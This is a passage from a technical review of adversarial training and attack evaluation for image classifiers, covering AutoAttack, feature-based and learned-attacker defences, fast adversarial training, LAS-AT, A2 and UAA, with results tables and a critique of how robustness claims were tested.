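APGD begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ε-ball, and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it goes back to the best perturbation found so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and more finely later, and the user doesn't have to choose a step size.

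The choice of loss matters more than the step size. The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, depends on the probability of the correct class. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 10 and two other classes scores of 8 and 5. The correct class has a probability of about 88%, and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change any of the classifier's answers, but it reduces the probability of the wrong classes to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and gives PGD no direction for its next step.

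Croce and Hein avoid this with the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR). Write z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three highest class scores, in descending order. For an image that the classifier gets right, the loss is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

In the example, it is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and multiplying the scores by 100 does not change it. The targeted version replaces z₂ in the numerator with the score of a chosen wrong class and slightly changes the denominator.

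One CIFAR-10 classifier in their test had almost exactly this problem. APGD-CE left it with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. With the cross-entropy loss, replacing the best fixed-step version of PGD with APGD lowered average accuracy across 43 classifiers from 54.84% to 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it further, to 48.53%.

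Compared with the best attack on the same classifier, APGD-CE left accuracy up to 89 points higher, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Targeted APGD-DLR never left it more than 12 points higher. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on all nine MNIST classifiers, but it was usually weaker than the others on colour photographs.

All but one of 49 deterministic classifiers from published defences had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original papers reported. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight.

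AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the test used units that make its output discontinuous, which makes its gradients unreliable. FAB did not fool it on any additional images, and the four attacks together reduced its accuracy to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack for twice as long with ten restarts, accuracy on 500 of the images fell to 8.0%. Randomized classifiers also need a modified version of AutoAttack that averages many gradients. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

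Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack was a later attempt to improve on the fixed set. Another, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), selects and combines attacks automatically. It uses RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defence models that lists each model's best known accuracy alongside its AutoAttack result.

### Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation

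Two defences from 2019 and 2020 had much higher robust accuracy under PGD than ordinary PGD training. Neither uses a learned attacker, but later learned-attacker methods built on both. Both defences search for perturbations that change the classifier's internal features instead of raising its classification loss.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, perturb a whole batch of images together. Their search starts from random noise and takes sign-gradient steps to raise the *optimal transport distance* between the clean and perturbed batches:

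D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

Here c measures how different the features of clean image xᵢ are from those of perturbed image x′ⱼ. T matches the two batches so that the weighted sum of these differences is as small as possible, giving every image the same total weight. The classifier then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

Zhang and Wang give two reasons for this choice. The search does not use the labels, so they cannot leak into the perturbations. It also accounts for how the images in a batch relate to each other, while an ordinary attack pushes each image separately toward the nearest decision boundary.

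But a large distance D does not mean that an attack succeeded. Suppose a batch has a cat with feature value 0 and a dog with feature value 1, the classifier separates them at 0.5, and c is the squared difference. A perturbation that swaps the two values fools the classifier on both images, yet D is zero because each perturbed image matches the other clean one. Pushing the values outward to −1 and 2 gives D = 1 but moves both images farther from the decision boundary, so the classifier still labels them correctly. Real batches and features are far more complicated, but the definition of D does not rule out such perturbations.

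The training objective is therefore no longer a min-max problem, as Zhang and Wang point out. A low loss at the perturbation that maximizes D does not guarantee a low loss elsewhere in the ε-ball, even if the search finds that perturbation exactly.

Adversarial interpolation moves the features toward those of another image and softens the training label. These are Croce and Hein's results for both defences on CIFAR-10, with PGD training and L2L-DA for comparison:

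| | PGD training | L2L-DA | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.14% | 78.91% | 89.98% | 90.25% |
| Reported robust accuracy | 47.04% | 37.40% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 37.76% | 64.42% | 71.40% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.28% | 34.96% | 37.29% | 37.54% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 35.50% | 38.48% | 38.99% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 44.33% | 59.12% | 66.88% |
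| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 34.95% | 36.64% | 36.45% |

Under AutoAttack, feature scattering lost 24 points and adversarial interpolation lost 32. Both ended up less robust than PGD training, which they had seemed to beat by a wide margin. PGD training and L2L-DA lost only two to three points, which suggests that AutoAttack was not too harsh on defenses in general.

Running ordinary PGD for more steps would not have revealed the problem. According to figures that Baytaş and Deb collected, feature scattering had 70.5% accuracy under PGD-20 and 68.6% under PGD-100, so the attack seemed to have nearly converged. The designers' own 100-step C&W test gave 60.6%. That drop was a clue that the choice of loss mattered, but it was far too small to show how much.

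Two other tests would have raised suspicion. Square Attack, a black-box attack, beat the white-box APGD-CE on both defences, whereas on PGD training it was about eight points weaker than APGD-CE. Very large steps also worked better than small ones. With the cross-entropy loss, PGD left feature scattering with 66.79% accuracy at a step size of ε/4 and 57.31% at 2ε. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such large steps as an informed random search. It probably worked because these defences had made the loss hard to climb in small steps.

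One possible explanation for the advantage of targeted attacks is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. An attack on this loss lowers the score of the correct class and raises every other score in proportion to that class's current probability. If the nine wrong classes have similar probabilities, the attack raises all nine scores at once, although only one has to overtake the correct class. Adversarial interpolation encourages similar probabilities because it trains on labels that spread nearly half their weight over the wrong classes.

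The comparison of targeted and untargeted DLR attacks fits this explanation. Targeting nine classes separately lowered accuracy by 1.75 points for PGD training, but by 11.67 for feature scattering and 11.86 for adversarial interpolation. The explanation is still only plausible, because Croce and Hein did not vary the training labels.

### What this means for the 79.20%

Jiang and colleagues reported 79.20% accuracy under PGD-100 for adversarial interpolation with their Grad attacker. Croce and Hein tested only the original interpolation method, so any claim about the Grad variant's accuracy under AutoAttack is an inference.

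There are good reasons to expect the variant's accuracy to fall a lot under stronger attacks. It keeps the original's feature-based search and softened labels, and replaces only the step that computes the perturbation. It also shows the same symptom as the original, since in Jiang and colleagues' experiments C&W lowered the accuracy of both versions by about six points more than PGD did. Their checks for gradient masking covered only the classifiers trained without interpolation.

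The size of the claimed robustness is another reason to doubt it. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, the most robust had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers had used additional training data. An accuracy near 79%, or even the variant's 73.46% under C&W, would have been far higher than that.

If the variant's 79.20% accuracy under C&W fell by as many points under AutoAttack as the original's reported accuracy did, it would be about 41%. If it fell by the same proportion, it would be about 39%. These are rough guesses, and the Grad attacker may have fixed part of the problem, since C&W accuracy in the same experiments was only 61.69% without it. But without an AutoAttack result for the variant, the 79.20% should not count as evidence that learned attackers beat PGD training.

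### A generator that starts from noise

*Robustness-via-Synthesis*, by Baytaş and Deb, combines the feature distance of Zhang and Wang with a learned attacker. The generator's only input is 640 random numbers. One fully connected layer and three convolutional layers turn these numbers into a perturbation for a 32 × 32 colour image, and clipping keeps the result inside the ε-ball.

The generator trains to raise D, with the squared Euclidean distance between features as the cost c. The classifier trains to lower

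L( f(x + g(z)), y ) + D

so it has to classify the perturbed images correctly and also keep their features close to those of the clean images. Each network takes one step per batch.

Baytaş and Deb argue that training needs varied perturbations more than it needs the strongest ones. In their view, PGD repeatedly pushes images in similar directions and to the edge of the ε-ball, so the classifier overfits to that kind of attack and loses clean accuracy. They therefore start from noise and measure D over the whole batch. They also avoid a tanh at the output because, in their experience, it drove most values to exactly −1 or 1.

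Clipping doesn't fully solve that problem, because an output value that goes past ε for a given random input has zero gradient. The value can then change only when gradients from other inputs or outputs update the weights they share.

The evidence for diversity is also indirect. Baytaş and Deb perturbed each test image with 100 random inputs and measured how far its features moved. The average distance shrank during training, as expected if the classifier was becoming more robust, while the spread stayed about the same. This suggests that the generator did not settle on one output, but it doesn't show that the perturbations were strong, since varied perturbations can all be weak.

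### An accuracy that keeps falling

Here are the CIFAR-10 results that Baytaş and Deb give for their method and for PGD training, all with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Noise generator | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% |
| PGD-7 | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD-20 | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD-100 | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| C&W, 20 steps | 41.21% | 46.99% |
| C&W, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |

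The generator-trained classifier's accuracy is 19 points higher than the PGD-trained classifier's under PGD-7, but 19 points lower under the longest C&W attack. Increasing PGD from 7 to 100 steps lowers its accuracy by 20.4 points, compared with 4.4 for the PGD-trained classifier. Increasing C&W from 20 to 100 steps lowers it by another 13.7 points, compared with 0.5.

The extra steps in longer attacks help here only because the search has to keep changing direction. They aren't needed to reach farther, since the step size was 2/255 and four steps in one direction are enough to go from the clean image to the edge of the ε-ball. On the PGD-trained classifier, a 20-step attack finds nearly all the adversarial examples that a 100-step attack finds. Those for the generator-trained classifier take longer to find, but the extra computing time is no real obstacle for an attacker.

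All the figures in the column are for the same classifier and ε-ball, so the lowest one is the best estimate of its robustness. The 69.02% mainly reflects how few adversarial examples PGD can find in seven steps. Even the 27.54% is probably too high, since accuracy was still dropping quickly between 20 and 100 steps. The large gap between PGD-100 and C&W also resembles the pattern in feature scattering, where a targeted attack on score differences later found many more adversarial examples.

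Most of the five warning signs would have missed this. PGD was stronger than FGSM, and direct attacks were stronger than transferred ones, which left accuracy between 71% and 75%. It was more informative to check whether an attack had converged by running it for longer and on another loss. Passing that check is not enough, though, because PGD had looked nearly converged on feature scattering.

The C&W figures may be hard to compare with the PGD ones, because Baytaş and Deb describe the C&W attacks as limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation but state the usual pixel limit for all the results. However, PGD training's 46.54% accuracy under C&W is close to its accuracy under PGD-100, which suggests that the C&W attack had a similar limit. Even without the C&W figures, the fall in accuracy under PGD is large.

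The method did better on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under the longest C&W attack was 38.25%, compared with 22.87% for PGD training, and on SVHN it was 46.33%, compared with 41.60%. These leads may be real, but feature scattering also led under every gradient attack in its own tests before AutoAttack reversed the order. Baytaş and Deb published in 2021, the year after AutoAttack appeared, but did not test against it.

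It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from the generator. Removing D from the classifier's loss lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-20 from 57.50% to 24.55%. Keeping D in that loss but training the generator on the ordinary classification loss lowered accuracy only to 52.01%. The generator's objective mattered much more on SVHN, where accuracy fell from 60.53% to 29.29%. Baytaş and Deb report no run with random noise in place of the generator, which would have shown whether a second network was needed.

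### Tests of learned-attacker defences

The table gives the hardest test in each original paper, with the resulting accuracy where available. The figures are for CIFAR-10 unless the row names another dataset. The table shows how thoroughly each defence was tested, but the accuracies can't be used to rank the defences because the networks and some of the perturbation limits differ.

| Defence | Hardest test in the original paper | AutoAttack by Croce and Hein | Other rerun |
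|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One gradient step | Not tested | |
| Hamm and Mehra, AttNet with penalty | FGSM, 26.9% | Not tested | |
| Jiang and colleagues, Grad | PGD-100, 47.72% | Not tested | 47.14% under PGD-100, in Dong and colleagues' version |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2-Step | PGD-100, 52.12% | Not tested | |
| Jiang and colleagues, Grad with interpolation | C&W, 73.46% | Not tested | |
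| Wang and Yu, wide classifier | PGD-10, 49.55% | Not tested | |
| Jang and colleagues, L2L-DA | 37.40% | 34.95% | 44.19% at worst on a larger network, by Xiong and Hsieh |
| Dong and colleagues, Gaussian generator | Worst of six attacks, 50.04% | Not tested | |
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet with a very small ε, 28.6% | Not tested | 0.0%, by Madaan and colleagues |
| Xiong and Hsieh, with TRADES | Worst of several attacks, 54.11% | Not tested | |
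| Baytaş and Deb | C&W, 27.54% | Not tested | |

L2L-DA is the only learned-attacker defence in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack test. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy held up about as well as PGD training's, which suggests that its designers had tested it properly on that dataset. On MNIST, its reported accuracy was higher than PGD training's (94.61% against 89.62%), but under AutoAttack it was slightly lower (87.99% against 88.50%).

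Square Attack caused nearly all of the drop for L2L-DA. It left 88.00% accuracy on its own, while the three gradient-based attacks left between 93.56% and 94.74%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, and a gradient-free attack doing better than white-box attacks is one of the five warning signs. PGD training showed the same sign on MNIST, but the gap between APGD-CE and Square Attack was only two points. Training against a learned attacker had apparently made the classifier's gradients less useful to attackers without making the classifier more robust.

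Some of the untested figures are more reliable than others. Dong and colleagues, like Xiong and Hsieh, combined several attacks, including C&W, so their figures are less likely to fall by 20 or 30 points. Wang and Yu's 49.55% rests on ten steps of PGD, which is much weaker evidence. C&W was stronger than PGD for Slim Grad, as it was for feature scattering, so a targeted attack might lower Slim Grad's accuracy considerably. For the full Grad and 2-Step attackers, C&W was weaker than PGD.

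### Why surviving one's own attacker proves little

A classifier's accuracy under the attacker it trained with is close to what its training optimizes. Training can raise this accuracy by making the classifier robust, but the accuracy can be just as high if the attacker has collapsed.

A new attacker trained against the finished classifier is a better test. Baytaş and Deb did this with AdvGAN, whose generator learns to fool a fixed classifier. The accuracy of their own classifier, which had been trained against a generator, fell from 94.17% to 72.44%. The accuracy of the PGD-trained classifier, trained without one, fell only from 87.25% to 84.98%. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the new generator also lowered the accuracy of the generator-trained classifier much more than that of the PGD-trained one.

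Even a test against a new generator can be far too easy, because that generator also has an amortization gap. C&W lowered the same CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 27.54%, 45 points below its accuracy against the new generator.

Low accuracy under a classifier's own attacker is more informative than high accuracy because it shows that the attacker was still strong at the end of training, as Grad's was. But only attacks that the classifier could not influence during training can measure its robustness.

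## 2021–2022: networks that start or steer gradient attacks

Most of the learned attackers described so far produced whole perturbations, and stronger tests left little evidence that they made classifiers more robust than PGD training does. They were also attractive for their speed, but by early 2020 two methods without a second network had made adversarial training nearly as fast as ordinary training. Researchers then used the network only to set a gradient attack's starting point or settings, and computed the perturbation with hand-designed gradient steps.

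### Two cheap rivals

The backward pass that gives PGD its pixel gradient could also give the gradient for the weights θ at little extra cost, but PGD training doesn't use it. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both gradients. Their *free adversarial training* repeats these steps m times on each batch:

1. Run the perturbed batch through the classifier. One backward pass gives the gradients for θ and for the pixels.
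2. Update θ to lower the loss.
3. Move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to the ε-ball.

The next batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one. Training makes 1/m as many passes through the dataset to keep the total number of weight updates the same. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 passes.

On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network took 785 minutes to train this way, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 46.33% under PGD-20 with ten restarts and 85.96% on clean images, while the PGD-trained network had 45.53% and 87.25%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* reran the method on a similar network and obtained 46.13% robust accuracy.

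The method was weaker on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, a free-trained ResNet-50 had 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100. Training with two PGD steps raised this to 36.3% but took about 3.5 times as long.

Shafahi and colleagues had considered using generator networks to save time, but they objected that training with a generator is slower than standard training and that it is hard to build one expressive enough for ImageNet.

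Wong and colleagues then asked why free training works at all, since its perturbation steps are the same as FGSM's. The perturbation carried over from the previous batch has no particular connection to the new images. They suspected that it helps simply because it isn't zero, and tested this by training with FGSM from different starting points. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37% accuracy under PGD, almost as much as a random start, while starting from zero gave no robustness.

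FGSM with a random start needs two pairs of passes per batch, so an epoch takes twice as long as in free training. But free training needs many more epochs. The next table shows how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. All three used half-precision arithmetic and a *cyclic* learning rate, which rises and then falls once during the run:

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
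|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

With these speed-ups, seven-step PGD training was as fast as free training. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM training took 12 hours and free training took 52, and both reached about 43% accuracy against PGD attacks.

This weakened the case for learned attackers. Training with Jiang and colleagues' Grad attacker had taken 5.8 times as long as ordinary training, whereas FGSM training takes only about twice as long and has no second network that can collapse.

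With a full run, PGD training was still 4.6 points more robust than the best FGSM training, and a random start doesn't always prevent catastrophic overfitting. Goodwin and colleagues point out that both fast methods were designed for a limit on each pixel, so they don't automatically carry over to other limits. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training for its adversarially trained models, and *SORA* (2026), a work on fast adversarial training, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline.

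### A learned starting point

If a random start helps FGSM, a well-chosen one might help more. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, trained a small generator to choose it. Their method, FGSM-SDI, works as follows:

1. Compute the sign s of the pixel gradient at the clean image.
2. The generator g turns the image and s into a starting perturbation η = ε · g(x, s).
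3. Take one FGSM step from there, δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y)) ).
4. Update the classifier to lower the loss at x + δ.

Every 20 classifier steps, the generator also updates φ to raise that loss. The generator has only three layers, and the middle one is a residual block. The attack always ends with an FGSM step against the current classifier, so it doesn't depend on the generator alone.

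The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so in ordinary backpropagation the gradient reaches the generator's parameters φ only through the starting perturbation η, and only at pixels that the final clip leaves unchanged. Suppose ε and the FGSM step are both 8. If the perturbation at a pixel starts at 4 and the step adds 8, the result is clipped from 12 to 8, and small changes to the start have no effect. If it starts at −4, the same step takes it to 4, which is not clipped, so the gradient passes through. If the loss is still rising there, the gradient pushes the start upward. The generator therefore learns mainly from pixels where its start and the FGSM step have opposite signs.

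In these experiments, robustness rose as the interval between generator updates grew from 1 to 20 steps, then fell slightly at longer intervals. Wang and Yu, by contrast, had found that extra generator steps improved robustness. Frequent updates may matter less here because the generator, like Grad, receives the current gradient. Taking several steps at each update also helped, especially early in training.

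These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the best checkpoint of each run. The long schedule has 110 epochs, and the short one has 30 with a cyclic learning rate:

| Training | AutoAttack, long | Minutes, long | AutoAttack, short | Minutes, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.68% | 265 | 46.83% | 71 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 45.11% | 119 | – | – |
| PGD, 2 steps | 44.47% | 77 | – | – |
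| Free, m = 8 | 42.17% | 215 | 40.30% | 59 |
| FGSM, random start | 37.07% | 51 | 42.92% | 15 |
| FGSM-SDI | 48.50% | 83 | 46.21% | 23 |

FGSM-SDI nearly matches the accuracy of ten-step PGD training in about a third of the time. On the larger WRN-34-10, it similarly reaches 51.17% in 533 minutes, compared with 51.67% in 1,914 minutes for PGD training. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of paired forward and backward passes, which is three per batch for FGSM-SDI and eleven for ten-step PGD. The generator adds little training time, since two-step PGD training, which computes the same number of gradients, was only six minutes faster.

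The lead over faster methods is less certain. On the long schedule, FGSM with a random start trails by 11 points, but it collapsed around epoch 70, before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Its best checkpoint had therefore trained only at the high learning rate. On the short schedule, where it didn't collapse, it trails by 3.3 points and trains in two thirds of the time.

The times reported for free training are also misleading. Jia and colleagues did not divide the number of epochs by m, so each free-trained classifier went through about eight times as many updates as intended. With the usual division, the long run would have taken about 27 minutes instead of 215, though its accuracy might also have differed.

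On larger problems, FGSM-SDI performed comparably to PGD training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.00% on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 16.00% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, it led by 1.7 points under PGD-50 but trailed by 1.7 points under C&W and 0.25 under AutoAttack. On the full ImageNet dataset, PGD was the only attack tested. At ε = 4/255, FGSM-SDI had 36.63% accuracy under PGD-50 after 67 hours of training, compared with 35.41% after 211 hours for PGD training.

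### What the generator contributes

Two-step PGD is the natural control, because it computes two gradients per image just as FGSM-SDI does but has no generator. FGSM-SDI is four points more robust. Varying the generator's input shows where those points might come from:

| Generator's input | Clean | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 73.34% | 36.72% | 0.00% |
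| Gradient sign | 86.08% | 44.26% | 44.26% |
| Both | 84.86% | 48.52% | 47.91% |

The generator does no better than two-step PGD when its only input is the gradient sign. When its only input is the image, training ends in catastrophic overfitting, even though every attack still finishes with an FGSM step. The benefit appears when the generator receives both inputs.

Step size could explain part of the four-point difference. The two-step control started from the clean image and used steps of ε/2, so a pixel reached the edge of the ε-ball only if both steps pointed the same way. The four-step control, with steps of ε/4, had the same weakness. Ten-step PGD with the usual step of 2/255 can travel two and a half times the distance to the edge. Clean accuracy was above 86% for both controls, compared with 84.86% for FGSM-SDI and 82.32% for ten-step PGD, which also suggests that the controls were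 weak attacks. Two-step PGD with larger steps would have been a better control.

Jia and colleagues credit the gain to more diverse perturbations, but the generator has no random input, so at any point in training it gives each image only one start. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the attack is stronger. During training, ten-step PGD fooled the classifier most often, followed by FGSM-SDI and then two-step PGD. The classifiers trained with these attacks ranked in the same order for robustness.

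Gradient attacks may not need a network to find a good starting point. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) considers both random and learned starts and chooses a random one, which moves every pixel up or down by ε/2. It says this start gives comparable robustness with less training computation when the step size is suitable.

### Settings chosen by trial and reward

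PGD has settings that someone has to pick, and the same ones usually apply to every image throughout training. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, let a network choose them for each image. In one training step:

1. The *strategy network*, a ResNet-18, takes the image x and outputs probabilities for three settings. These are the size limit ε, from 3 to 15 on the 0–255 scale, the step size, from 1 to 6, and the number of steps, from 3 to 15.
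2. The method draws one value for each setting, which together form a strategy a.
3. PGD attacks the current classifier with strategy a.
4. The classifier updates θ to lower its loss on the result.

The strategy network can't learn from ordinary backpropagation. There is no such thing as 7.3 PGD steps, so the loss has no slope with respect to the number of steps, and drawing a value at random also breaks the chain of derivatives from the loss back to φ. Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, a *policy gradient* method from reinforcement learning, which only needs to know how good each drawn strategy turned out to be. If R is the reward, the update follows

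∇J ≈ mean over i of [ R(xᵢ, aᵢ) · ∇_φ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Each update makes the drawn strategy more or less likely in proportion to its reward. For example, suppose strategies A and B have equal scores, so a softmax gives each a probability of one half. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 3. Drawing B changes B's score by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and drawing A changes it by 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The average change is 0.5, which equals the slope of the expected reward with respect to B's score. The estimate from any single draw is noisy, so the network needs many draws to learn.

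The reward itself has three parts:

R = L_att − 2 · L_next − 4 · L_clean

L_att is the classifier's loss on the images that strategy a produced. The other two terms use a copy of the classifier that has taken one training step on those images. L_next is the copy's loss under a standard PGD attack with ε = 8 and ten steps of size 2, and L_clean is the copy's loss on clean images.

The extra terms matter because the strategy network can choose ε. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so a network rewarded only for L_att would have an incentive to choose ε = 15 every time. L_next and L_clean reward strategies that improve the classifier's robustness at the ε used for testing and its accuracy on ordinary images. Training the noise generator of Madaan and colleagues also involved looking one training step ahead, but it required differentiating through that step, whereas a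 policy gradient needs only the resulting reward values.

Computing this reward is expensive, since it takes a trial update and another full PGD attack. If the strategy network updates at every classifier step, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes 1,378 minutes, compared with 261 for PGD training. Jia and colleagues settled on an interval of 40, which takes 365 minutes, or 40% longer than PGD training. (They describe the interval as 40 strategy updates per classifier update, but the falling times fit only the reverse.)

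The ablation on ResNet-18 shows how much each part of the reward adds:

| Reward | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_att only | 81.83% | 53.88% | 49.06% |
| With L_next | 81.54% | 53.98% | 49.34% |
| With L_clean | 81.90% | 53.89% | 49.20% |
| With both | 82.30% | 54.29% | 49.89% |

The two extra terms together add 0.8 points under AutoAttack, but each adds at most 0.3 alone, which is within the usual variation between runs. In the same work, plain PGD training had 53.15% accuracy under PGD-10. In the FGSM-SDI experiments, PGD training of a ResNet-18 had 48.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the whole method gains about 1.2 points on this network.

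During training, the strategy network at first drew ε from its whole range and later concentrated on a few large values. A hand-written schedule that goes from small to large ε might therefore make the network unnecessary. Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with three hand-made schemes that go from weak to strong attacks. The best of the three had 49.86% accuracy under PGD-20, and LAS-AT had 55.61%.

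The LAS-AT paper took its figures for the hand-made schemes from an earlier paper, where plain PGD training reached only 45.8%. Its own PGD-trained classifier on the same architecture reached 55.08%, so better training settings could account for nearly all of LAS-AT's apparent lead over hand-made schedules. The paper also reports that LAS-AT beat random search and two other automatic ways of choosing settings from the same ranges, under every attack tested. This is better evidence that learning helps, but it doesn't replace a comparison with PGD at a larger fixed ε or with a simple rising schedule.

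### An attack assembled step by step

*A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) keeps ε and the number of steps fixed and uses the network to choose one of seven operations for each step. Four are gradient steps, with or without the sign function and with or without *momentum*, which carries over part of earlier steps. Two add Gaussian or uniform noise, and the last does nothing, which lets the attack stop early. Ten steps allow about 282 million sequences of operations, including PGD.

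The network makes its choice with *attention*, a method of scoring options against a query. Each attack step goes like this:

1. A learned matrix turns the classifier's current pixel gradient into a short vector, the query.
2. Each operation has its own learned vector. Its score is the inner product of that vector with the query.
3. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the method draws one operation.
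4. Five possible step sizes, from 0.0001 to 1 times a set maximum, get scores in the same way. The step uses their weighted average.

After the last step, the classifier takes one training step to lower its loss and the attacker takes one to raise it.

Drawing an operation at random again blocks the gradient, but A2 uses *Gumbel-softmax* instead of policy gradients. It adds random noise to the scores and applies a softmax sharpened to put nearly all the weight on one operation. The result closely approximates a random draw but changes smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass through. This works because every operation produces a perturbation, and perturbations can be mixed. A2 can also choose to do nothing, which replaces LAS-AT's choice of step count.

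A2's attacker network has 7.9 million parameters, 17% as many as the classifier, but it adds little time because the classifier's passes take up most of it. A ten-step attack took 157.6 seconds with A2 and 147.1 seconds with PGD. Training with a more elaborate method took 970 seconds per epoch with A2 and 920 seconds without.

Xu and colleagues first trained the attacker against fixed classifiers. Ten steps of A2 left one classifier with 59.67% accuracy, compared with 60.22% after ten steps of PGD and 59.64% after twenty, so ten A2 steps were about as strong as twenty PGD steps. With a larger maximum step size, twenty A2 steps left 59.34%, slightly less than the 59.49% after a hundred PGD steps. The attack's strength depends on learning, since the untrained attacker, which combined operations more or less at random, was much weaker and needed 10 to 20 epochs to become effective. Xu and colleagues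 report no classifier trained against random choices of operation, a comparison that would show how much of the strength gained by learning turns into robustness.

### Do the gains need other additions?

LAS-AT and A2 can both replace the PGD attack inside other training methods. One of these is TRADES. Another is *adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP), which also shifts the classifier's weights in a harmful direction before each update, so that training favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Both groups tested WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

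| Base method | Without LAS-AT | With LAS-AT | Without A2 | With A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.69% | 53.58% | 47.04% | 48.36% |
| TRADES | 53.40% | 54.15% | 53.08% | 55.03% |
| AWP | 53.90% | 55.52% | 54.04% | 54.86% |

LAS-AT's gain doesn't depend on weight perturbation. It adds 1.9 points to plain PGD training and raises clean accuracy from 85.17% to 86.23%. Without weight perturbation, it also adds 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. FGSM-SDI also used the ordinary loss and no weight perturbation. None of the three methods includes *weight averaging*, in which the final classifier uses an average of its weights over training.

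The first row for A2 is hard to trust. Its PGD baseline is more than four points below the one in the LAS-AT experiments, and the A2-trained classifier is both less robust than that stronger baseline and less accurate on clean images (84.54% compared with 85.17%). The A2 baseline's 87.30% clean accuracy and 56.10% under FGSM match the figures Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, and its 47.04% matches the figure Jiang and colleagues had copied for that network under PGD-20, not AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues may have assembled the baseline's figures from published results instead of training the classifier under their own settings.

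A2's baselines for TRADES and AWP agree closely with those in the LAS-AT work, so its gains of 2.0 and 0.8 points over them are more believable. Tests with a smaller network also suggest that A2 adds little to plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, where its best checkpoint raised accuracy under PGD-20 only from 52.79% to 52.96%. On SVHN, the gain was 3.4 points at the best checkpoint but 0.3 at the end of training. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 0.9 points at the best checkpoint became a loss of 0.5 by the end. With AWP, the gains lasted to the end of training on all three datasets, so adding AWP does seem to matter for A2.

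LAS-AT's lead is smaller against a carefully tuned large classifier. A 70-layer network trained with LAS-AT and AWP reached 57.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.20% for the most robust published classifier that used no extra training data.

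## 2023–2026: frozen generators, robust training at scale and paired language models

LAS-AT and A2 use a network to steer a gradient attack, so every batch still needs a new search against the current classifier. *The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes that search. Its Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA) is an attack generator that is fully trained before the defending classifier's training begins. The lead of the most robust published classifiers, however, comes mainly from very large sets of synthetic training images.

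### A generator trained against random classifiers

UAA works in two stages:

1. At the start of each epoch, a stand-in classifier gets new random weights, which then stay fixed for the whole epoch. The generator takes an image and trains to raise this classifier's loss. After ten epochs, the generator's weights φ are frozen.
2. The real classifier trains for 100 epochs on images that the frozen generator has perturbed. Other image edits can be added, such as erasing random patches.

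The generator shrinks the image, processes it and enlarges the result. Clipping keeps its output inside the ε-ball. The generator produces one number per pixel rather than one per colour channel, so it presumably brightens or darkens each pixel without changing the colours separately.

Wang and colleagues change the stand-in's weights so often because they want perturbations that work on any classifier. A generator that always attacked the same network could exploit that network's peculiarities. But as they describe the method, they never train the stand-in, so its outputs are unrelated to what the images show.

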